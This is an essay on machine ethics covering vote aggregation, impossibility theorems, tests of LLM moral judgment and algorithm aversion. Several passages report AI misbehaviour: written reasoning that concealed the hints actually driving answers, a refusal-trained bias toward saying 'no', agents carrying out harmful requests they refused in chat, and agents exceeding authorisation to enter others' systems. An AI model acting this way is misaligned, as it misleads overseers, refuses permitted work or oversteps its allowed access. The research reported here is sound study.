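1. Collect comparisons. They had 18.3 million, from 1.3 million players.
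2. Learn a model of each player. The model gives the player a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls or male athletes in a group, and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up.
3. Average the weights of all the players.
4. In a crash, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

In the second step, the probability that a player prefers outcome x to outcome z is:

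P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β is the player's list of weights, β · (x − z) is the gap between the two scores, and Φ is a standard curve that turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the car's choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters. Any rule that treats the options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support, will accept the outcome with the highest average score. This is true only because the third step has already merged the players into one model, which treats the remaining disagreement as random variation around a single set of scores.

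In a test on 3,000 dilemmas, the shortcut picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the separate models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. These figures measure how well the average reproduces the vote, not whether the players' opinions are good.

Each player's model is also rough, because it has 23 weights and the average player gave only about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expect many of the errors to cancel out. They concede that people may object to any use of sex or profession to decide who lives, and they want the car to use the vote only when engineering and the law don't settle what it should do. Some of them also helped a food charity in Pittsburgh use the method to decide who receives donations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs, and the models predicted their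 choices about 90% of the time. That seems a much better use of the method, because the voters knew the work and were affected by the result.

### The answer the game left out

A Moral Machine player who thought a car should ignore people's sex still had to choose whether it killed the men or the women. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this forced choice made people appear to want unequal treatment. They ran a simplified version of it, and another version in which people could also choose equal treatment for both groups. Given that option, people overwhelmingly preferred equal treatment regardless of features such as sex, age and status. The size of the majority depends on how the question describes equality, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

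Both sets of answers can be sincere. Someone may think that a car should ignore age, and also that it should save the child if it has to choose between a child and an old man. The game measured the second opinion, but a government deciding what carmakers may program needs to know the first. Germany's ban looks popular judged by Bigman and Gray's results, though it looks unpopular judged by the Moral Machine's. The kidney researchers had a similar problem until they gave people the option of flipping a coin.

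Equal treatment doesn't settle what the car should do, though. The car will still hit somebody, and a rule that ignores age and sex could require it to stay in its lane, choose at random or save the larger group. People who agree on equal treatment may disagree about which of these rules to use.

Averaging makes the forced choice more harmful. If the average weight for women is even slightly above zero, the car will save the woman whenever nothing else differs, so a slight preference that most players would have been happy to drop becomes a fixed policy.

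### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority fares when a car uses the average of people's weights. They imagined two groups, each with a list of weights that all its members share. If we draw each list as an arrow, the angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all cases.

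A minority with 30% of the population might expect to win 30% of the disputes. But the average arrow lies 23 degrees from the majority's and 67 degrees from the minority's, so the minority wins only 23/90 of them. It does worse when the groups are further apart:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

So the minority loses most when it disagrees most with the majority. These figures also assume that everyone answers honestly. If people know that their answers will control real cars, they have a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always adjust its answers so that the average exactly matches what it wants, whatever the minority says. In any stable outcome, where neither group gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Its members don't need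 to coordinate, since each only has to know roughly what the average is and how big the groups are. When the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no stable outcome.

Other rules have their own faults. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean stops any one person from gaining by lying, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and using her weights for everybody gives the minority its 30% on average and leaves nobody with a reason to lie, but a lottery then decides the moral code of every car in the country. Feffer and colleagues don't think a better formula would be enough, and want the people affected to debate the question as well as vote on it.

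### Three voters in a circle

The trouble is not confined to averages. Suppose a council of three has to rank three rules for driverless cars:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | fewest deaths | never swerve | protect passengers |
| Kofi | never swerve | protect passengers | fewest deaths |
| Lena | protect passengers | fewest deaths | never swerve |

Ines and Lena prefer "fewest deaths" to "never swerve". Ines and Kofi prefer "never swerve" to "protect passengers". Kofi and Lena prefer "protect passengers" to "fewest deaths". Each rule loses to another by two votes to one, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. If the chair has them vote on two rules, and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. She can therefore get any rule she likes by saving it for the second vote.

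The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that they are part of a general problem. He set out conditions that a rule for combining people's rankings ought to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a consistent group ranking, so if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.
- If everybody prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
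- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of some third option.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these. Arrow's own proof takes some work, but there is a short one for three voters if the rule also treats all voters and all options alike. The fourth condition then means that every two-to-one split must have the same result, whoever is on each side:

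1. Suppose the two always win. Then the council's votes go round in a circle.
2. Suppose the one always wins. The circle then runs the other way.
3. Suppose every such split is a tie. Let the rankings be x-y-z, x-z-y and y-x-z. Then x ties with y, and y ties with z, so x must tie with z. But all three voters prefer x to z, so the group has to rank x higher.

Every possibility breaks a condition, so no such rule exists.

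### What designers give up

Designers can stop requiring the rule to work for all possible rankings. If the council were choosing a speed limit near a school, each member would probably have a favourite and like other limits less the further they were from it. Majority voting then has no cycles, as Duncan Black showed in 1948, and with an odd number of voters the middle voter's favourite wins. Discussion may help produce such rankings. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that after people met to deliberate on a public issue, more of their rankings fitted along a single line, particularly if the issue had received little attention before. Disputes about who should die in a crash mix several principles and may not fit on a line.

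Most practical voting rules give up the condition about third options instead. The Borda rule (one point for every option ranked below) always produces a consistent ranking, but irrelevant options can change the winner, as in Jason's hiring decision. Adding a near copy of an option can also change the winner. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B, so A wins. If B′ is added, a near copy of B that everyone ranks just below it, the three rank A, B, B′ and the two rank B, B′, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2, so B wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

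A third approach is to collect scores, which carry more information than rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues do this when they average weights, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to their method. But they have to assume that one person's point is worth the same as another's, and the same difficulty arises in weighing moral theories. In their model, someone who answers consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and so has more influence on the average, though it isn't obvious that she should.

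Some decisions may belong to one person and not to the group. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block it. The views of a million other users seem irrelevant to that choice. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even modest personal rights can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread. If each may decide whether he reads the book himself, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody reads it". Yet both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so every outcome loses to another.

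### Requirements that conflict for one person

A single person can run into the same kind of trouble with nobody to disagree with. Suppose a judge uses a score that flags people as likely to commit another crime. There are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of one and 20% of the other would reoffend. The score finds 80% of those people in each group, and 80% of its flags are right in each group, so it looks even-handed:

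| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group 2. This isn't a fault in the program. Write p for the share of a group who would reoffend, s for the share of those the score finds, and v for the share of flags that are right. Then the share of harmless people flagged is:

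p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group 2. If s and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the results have to differ too, unless every flag is right or the score finds nobody.

The judge could insist that the score wrongly flag at most 5% of the harmless people in each group, which allows only 25 wrong flags in group 1. If 80% of flags must still be right, the score can then flag only 100 of the 500 people in that group who would reoffend. Or she could let the score wrongly flag 20% of the harmless people in group 2 as well. That makes the rates equal, but it harms another 120 people without helping anyone in group 1. Only half of the flags in group 2 would then be right.

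Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in 2016 for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They asked that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of reoffending in both groups, that the two groups have the same average score among people who reoffend, and that they have the same average score among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

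Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk label. The company that made COMPAS replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides had a point, and no adjustment to the score could have satisfied them both while the rearrest rates differed. (Rearrest also isn't the same as reoffending, since it depends on where the police look.)

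Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has impossibility theorems too. If a million people each have a welfare of 100, adding another million at 10 each, whose lives are still worth living, seems to make things no worse. Putting all two million at 60 then looks like an improvement, because welfare is more equal and the total is higher. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and consistency requires calling it better than the first. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in 1984. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since identified several sets of even weaker conditions and proved that no theory can satisfy all the conditions in any one set, so any formula for valuing populations has to reject something that looks hard to deny.

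### Using the theorems to choose

The theorems show that designers can't promise to meet every condition at once, but not which condition to drop. The purpose of the system often helps with that choice. If the judge sends flagged people to prison, a wrong flag is a serious injustice, and a gap of 20% to 5% is hard to defend. If a flag only brings an offer of job training, the people the score misses matter more, and the judge might care most about finding the same share of them in each group.

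Conitzer and colleagues made a similar case for chatbots in their 2024 paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Developers train these systems on many people's comparisons of answers, so they already combine opinions, usually without considering which voting rule they are using. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when people disagree for reasons the training data doesn't record, the usual training method in effect ranks answers by the Borda rule. Adding a near copy of an answer can then change the winner, as B′ did, and language models produce near copies all the time. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer's group emphasizes avoiding this problem and using rules that give people no reason to lie.

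In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues found a more basic flaw. In a simplified setting where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, the usual training method can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. They also designed a rule that avoids this. Such work can rule out a method of combining opinions if nobody would defend it after seeing its results, but it can't determine what a company's chatbot should say about abortion.

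Baum and Slavkovik doubt that combining opinions can replace moral reasoning. Somebody has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their views and which rule to use, and each of these is a moral choice. They think that combining opinions only moves the moral question into these choices, often where fewer people can see it. Even treating all voters alike, which sounds uncontroversial, may be wrong when some have much more at stake or know much more about the matter.

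This objection is right, but it is a stronger argument against hiding the choices than against voting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers favoured statements with support across the different groups of opinion, which protects minorities more than a simple majority vote would. They disclosed this decision, so people can disagree with it.

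### Procedures that people can accept

When no rule commands agreement, people may still accept a decision because of how somebody reached it, as voters who lose an election usually do. Norman Daniels and James Sabin applied this thought to health care in 1997. They argued that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about which patients should come first, and asked what would make an insurer's or hospital's decisions legitimate all the same. Their answer has four parts:

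- The organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- People can challenge a decision, and the organisation revises its policy when new arguments or evidence come in.
- Somebody makes sure that all this happens.

A formal rule fits this scheme rather well. A hospital can publish a table of weights but not a doctor's instinct, and a patient who thinks her drinking shouldn't count can point to the line she objects to. The network that runs America's organ waiting lists already puts proposed changes out for public comment. Baum and Slavkovik reach much the same conclusion, asking that a machine's decisions be traceable to stated reasons and open to challenge and revision.

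People can disagree about procedures too. A minority that expects to lose every vote has little reason to support majority rule, and Daniels and Sabin's second condition depends on some agreement about which reasons are relevant. A fair procedure can also reach a terrible result, so there have to be rights it can't override, and people will dispute some of those as well. Even so, a procedure requires less agreement than a complete moral theory would. Ines, Kofi and Lena could accept a rule that came from a properly run public inquiry and would be reviewed after two years, without any of them changing their ranking.

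Appeals also work better for some machines than for others. A patient who has dropped down a waiting list can ask for a review while there is still time to help her. After a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the family can only ask for a rule change that might prevent future harm, so a carmaker has to do most of the explaining and consulting before it sells the car.

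## Whether today's models judge well enough to be relied on

A carmaker that has to justify its car's choices before selling it needs evidence of how the car will choose. If a robot follows written rules, a proof could provide some of that evidence. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so the evidence has to come from tests, and testers have no agreed set of correct answers to score the model against.

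Researchers usually call what they are testing for moral competence, which covers several abilities:

- reaching the verdicts that people reach
- noticing which facts of a case matter morally
- giving sound reasons
- giving the same answer when nothing relevant has changed
- acting accordingly

A model can have some of these without the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence also requires concern for others and responsibility, current models don't have it. Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a model can leave that question open and ask how well the model does on the list.

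Most studies have tested the first ability. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025:

| What the papers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model for its reasons | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tested whether the model picks out or weighs the relevant facts | 23 |
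| Checked whether verdicts were reasonable, even if they didn't match | 10 |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Let the model act in a changing situation | 2 |

None of them checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict.

Snoswell and his co-authors would ask a machine to be reasonable, as people ask of one another, rather than to find the one correct verdict. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, be able to justify them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Somebody still has to set the acceptable range, but that is often easier than choosing a verdict. For example, a committee divided over which of two patients should get a kidney can easily agree that race shouldn't decide it.

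### Agreeing with people

How well a model agrees with people depends on which people the testers ask. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other cultures. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested GPT on trolley problems and similar dilemmas, as a first step towards AI that helps judges, and found that its decisions differed markedly from people's.

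The choice of statistic also affects how closely a model appears to match human judgment. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 2, 3 and 4 out of 7, and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is perfect because the ratings rise together, but the model rates every act three points more wrong than people do. A researcher who reported only the correlation would make the model look like an excellent substitute for a survey.

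### Noticing what matters

The usual test case is a few sentences long and contains almost no irrelevant detail. Its author has chosen which facts matter and often signals them with words like "steal" or "lie". Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments in 2025 to find out how much this helps the models.

In the first, they gave 12 published cases to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. Both the models and the people had to list the morally relevant features, say how important each was and why, reach an overall judgement, and name any further information they would want. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these tasks. Every model did at least as well as the public on every task. GPT-4o had the largest lead at spotting relevant features, where its score implies people would prefer its answer to the human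 one about 58% of the time.

One of the cases was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man's dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made it famous decades ago, and textbooks have discussed it ever since. A model trained on those textbooks can repeat a good answer to it without being able to handle a new case.

For the second experiment, Kilov's team used 12 unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language and added irrelevant details. This time three of the six models were worse than the public at spotting the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that people would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. It and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

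The human standard was fairly high, since the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case. But the judges were ordinary people, who may have reacted to the style of an answer as much as to its content. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and they did no better than the public on any task. Philosophical training may not help with everyday cases. It is also possible that the judges couldn't recognise better moral reasoning, which would cast doubt on the models' results as well.

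Developers have since replaced all six models. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these already have successors. They dropped the comparison with people, partly because survey workers now use AI. One study they cite found AI-assisted answers in up to 45% of submissions. They also didn't want a model as the judge, because they would first have to know that it could spot what matters, which is the ability they were trying to measure.

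Their solution was to compare each model with itself:

1. The model lists the morally relevant features of a short case.
2. The researchers add something irrelevant to the case, such as an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated conversation.
3. The model makes a new list.
4. A separate program turns each feature into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest match in the other list and averages the similarities. Identical features score 1.

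Across 1,000 cases, the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Lists from two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what those features were about. A much smaller and older model scored about as low as unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least a severe failure.

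This is encouraging, but the researchers accept that stability isn't enough. A model that answered "harm, fairness and honesty" to every case would get a perfect score. The average can also hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists six features of an operation, including that the patient never agreed to it. After the additions, the model repeats the other five word for word but leaves that one out. If the closest match for the missing feature scores 0.6, the average is (5 × 1 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.93, which is higher than any of the eight models scored.

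The newer test may also be easier. The 2025 cases avoided moral language, while each 2026 case had to contain at least as much moral as non-moral vocabulary, according to a standard dictionary. Putting an irrelevant story about a holiday before a case leaves moral words such as "betrayed" in the case itself. The models may have improved, or the moral wording may have helped them. Finding out which would require testing the new models on the old kind of case.

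### Giving good reasons

MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected, and an automated judge checks which ones the answer meets. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) scored 13 models this way and got an average of 70.9 out of 100. They argue that the score is due more to the test than to the models.

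They first had the models write criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72. An answer that concentrates on the main issues can leave out a consideration that the model would have listed if asked. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. Some combined two requirements, such as that a proposal be both suitable and humane. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score rose to 89.3.

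The higher figure warrants caution. GPT-5.4 did the rewriting and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked it, and both were among the models scored. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, against 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores were also close before the rewrite, at 69.7 and 73.0. Either a very small model reasons about ethics nearly as well as one of the best models, or the test doesn't measure the difference between them. No people took the test, so nobody knows what a thoughtful person would score.

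A model can also list many considerations and still judge badly. In the transplant case, it could mention the patient's right to life, the five people who need organs and the public's fear of hospitals, yet recommend killing the patient. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

Google DeepMind has begun to plan tests that would go further. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) names three obstacles to such testing. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it (the "facsimile problem"). Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. And people around the world who use the same model have different moral outlooks. The paper calls for some tests that try to expose imitation and others that look for positive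 evidence of competence. UAB, one co-author's university, gives organ allocation as an example of a decision where people should have such evidence before relying on a model.

Testers could check whether a model is only imitating moral judgments by giving it a case that resembles a familiar wrong but isn't one. Suppose a surgeon takes a kidney from a healthy man who volunteered it to save his sister. A model that had only learned to condemn surgeons who take organs from healthy people would condemn this one too. The testers could then check whether the verdict changes when the man has not consented, and whether it stays the same when only the hospital's name is different.

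Other researchers have proposed alternatives to the roadmap's research plan. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing models for the structure that any coherent set of values needs, before anyone decides which values a model should have.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Even an excellent reason is poor evidence of a model's good judgment if it had nothing to do with the model's answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning would have misled readers about why the model gave its answer. Both models are now out of date, and most of the questions weren't about ethics, but the method would work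 for moral questions too.

For instance, a tester could give a model 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the applicant's name. If 80 decisions change and the model explains all of them by income and debts, its explanations are false in at least those 80 pairs. Xu, Zhu and Yan have done the first half of such a test, which is to check whether decisions change. They ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas that varied people's protected attributes, and found significant biases in every model. The direction of the bias depended on the model and the dilemma.

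A hospital official who reviews a model's recommendation will mostly look at its stated reasons. If those reasons are persuasive but false, her review does little to protect the patient.

### Changing the question

Rewording a question can change a model's moral verdict. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they preferred inaction more strongly than people did when the benefits of acting conflicted with a moral rule. In further studies, most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" whichever choice "no" stood for.

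404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because it means staying in the first case and helping in the second.

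Using both versions lets researchers separate the two biases. Take some invented figures for a model that answers each version many times:

| Question | Answers "no" | Stays in the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave and help? | 80% | 80% |
| Do you stay rather than help? | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 60% |

The model tends to answer "no" and, less strongly, to choose staying. A tester who asked only the first question would have reported that it chooses to stay 80% of the time.

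The bias towards answering "no" is clearly a mistake, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether somebody asks about leaving or about staying. The bias towards inaction is not so clearly wrong. Many deontologists think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, so they would often favour inaction too, and being more cautious than the average American doesn't make a model wrong. Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably come from that training. Companies train chatbots to turn down harmful requests, which may well teach them to say "no" more generally.

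The study used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and newer models have replaced all of them. Later research has found similar effects. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and Guyot's team used emotional stories from that study and found that the lists of relevant features stayed much the same. Together, these results suggest that a model could notice the same facts after a sad story but weigh them differently and reach a different verdict.

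*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements didn't hold up. The way a test is set up can also make models look worse than they are. RIET Lab, a research group, asked twelve models to apply moral principles and traced a large share of the low scores to the output format and its own framing of the task.

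### Hard choices that always come out the same way

*Crocodile Tears*, a December 2025 working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu from Harvard's Allen Lab, compares the difficulty a model reports in making a choice with what it chooses. The paper uses three kinds of trade-off from psychology. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value, such as workers' safety, and an ordinary one, such as profit. A routine trade-off is between ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off is between sacred values. In one tragic scenario, a company head can afford either a safer factory or a cleaner one.

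In April 2025 they put these choices to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2, 15 times each. The last three columns count the 60 trials:

| Trade-off | Average difficulty rating | Chose option 1 | Undecided | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

The models rated the tragic choices about twice as hard as the taboo ones, as people do. But people then split about evenly between the two options, while the models picked the same one in 87% of trials. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, since the models appear to agonise and then nearly always favour the same values. The researchers worry that users will trust a model because it seems to struggle.

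I don't think the numbers are evidence of insincerity. Asking one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, and a manager who finds the choice painful may still put workers' safety first every time. The order of the options could also explain part of the result. Option 1 was far ahead of option 2 even in the routine trade-offs, where neither should have had a moral advantage, and Oh and Demberg's results show how much presentation can matter. Swapping the options would have tested this. The models are also out of date, so the experiment is worth repeating with their successors.

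This uniformity matters, whatever its cause. If thousands of managers ask a chatbot about similar trade-offs, it may advise against the cleaner factory almost every time, although people would have been divided. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, because chatbots have learned from much of the same text. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected 29,134 choices between pairs of acts from ten newer models made by nine companies. Acts connected with authority had the highest average rating in eight of the models, and acts connected with sanctity had the lowest in all ten.

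### From answers to conduct

All of these tests ask a model what it thinks about a case, but a model that controls a computer or a hospital's booking system also acts. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will behave accordingly. They cite 2024 work by Priyanshu Kumar and others, which found that models that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when operating a web browser. They also cite a study in which Shomik Jain and colleagues showed models home-surveillance videos. The models nearly always said that there was no crime or that they couldn't tell, yet they recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos.

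In 2026, developers reported that AI agents had gone beyond what people had authorised, in some cases by getting into other organisations' computer systems. A model can correctly explain why nobody should do that, so its answers to moral questions don't establish that it will act well.

Part of the difference is that a question makes it clear that something moral is at stake. An agent booking surgeries has to detect for itself that a patient seems confused about what she has agreed to. Only one of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether models could find the moral issue in a raw stream of information, and it used text adventure games. An agent also has a task to finish. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues had agents play such games and found a tension between scoring points and behaving well.

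### Enough evidence for one job

The evidence doesn't justify relying on current models for moral decisions in general, but a hospital might be able to collect enough evidence to rely on one for a narrow job. For example, it might want a model to read interviews with people who have offered a kidney to a relative and flag anyone whose family may be pressuring them. Experienced staff would probably agree about most donors, so the testers would have something close to an answer key.

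The hospital would need full interviews that have never been online, including their irrelevant detail. Independent staff would decide which donors were under pressure before seeing the model's answers. Where the staff disagreed, the right response would be to refer the donor to a person. The testers would also change names, wording and question order, none of which should affect the result. They would add facts that should affect it, such as that the donor lives rent-free in the patient's house. If the model gave that fact as its reason for flagging the donor, they would delete the fact and check that the flag disappeared.

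After that, the model should work alongside the staff for some months without affecting any decision. It should have the same access it would have in real use, and the hospital should record everything the model does, including anything nobody asked for. If the developer updates the model, the hospital has to repeat the tests.

The number of cases also matters. If a model misses a share p of donors who are under pressure, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it misses none of 300 such donors, the hospital can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 donors under pressure, again with no misses. Few hospitals see that many, so several would have to pool their records, or staff would have to keep interviewing every donor and use the model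 only as an extra check. Staff miss some cases too, and the hospital should measure how many before it decides what miss rate to accept from the model.

The 1% limit holds only for donors like the ones in the test. If the hospital starts accepting donors who answer an appeal on social media, the pressure may come from money or publicity instead of the family, and the model may miss it. The model may also miss pressure in a chatbot conversation with a woman whose husband controls her bank account, since she tells only part of the story and may not think of his control as pressure. Even a perfect record with donors wouldn't help the hospital decide whether to let the model choose between two patients on the waiting list, because spotting a pressured donor doesn't involve weighing one patient's small children against another's four extra years of waiting.

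## What people say about who should decide

Even after collecting all that evidence, a hospital might find that its donors don't want a model involved. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human decision-maker even though a machine does as well or better. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), tested whether this extends to life-and-death decisions.

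Researchers ran nine studies with online workers in the United States and Canada. In most of them, some participants read about a person making a decision and others read about a machine making it. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. Together the answers gave a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

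In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the drone scenario, an officer or a computer fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad.

| Decision | Machine | Human |
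|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery, and Jason dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 |
| Surgery, and Jason recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

In the surgery and drone studies, the machine and the human made the same decision with the same result, so participants weren't simply objecting to worse decisions. The computer whose decision gave Jason back the use of his body even scored slightly lower than the doctor whose decision killed him, though the scores come from separate studies with slightly different wording.

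In several of the descriptions, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" while the doctor or officer had plenty, which favoured the human. When Bigman and Gray repeated the failed drone strike without those words, the gap shrank only from 1.28 to 1.12, so the wording explains little of it. The parole study is harder to interpret because it compared a computer with a committee of experts and community representatives. None of the studies included a decision with no moral side, so they can't show that the aversion is specific to morality, as Bigman and Gray acknowledge.

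The researchers also looked for ways to reduce people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose the computer system HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones and 64 chose Dr. Jones advised by HealthComp. In another study, participants learned how often each decision-maker's choices turned out well. When both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the machine and 28% chose the doctor, even though the doctor's decisions went wrong five times as often.

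The machine's advantage disappeared when each participant read about only one decision-maker. All of them knew that doctors average a 75% success rate, but raising the decision-maker's rate to 95% made no significant difference to the ratings. A doctor with a 75% success rate scored 2.94 and a machine with a 95% rate scored 2.63, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A health minister comparing two programmes would see both success rates, but a patient signing a consent form probably wouldn't.

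### Whether the objection is that machines have no mind

Bigman and Gray explain the aversion by mind perception, the extent to which people see something as having a mind. Its two dimensions are agency, which covers thinking, planning and communicating, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain, fear and happiness. People credited the machines with some agency and almost no experience. In the failed surgery, HealthComp scored 2.31 for agency and 1.12 for experience, compared with 4.10 and 3.96 for Dr. Jones.

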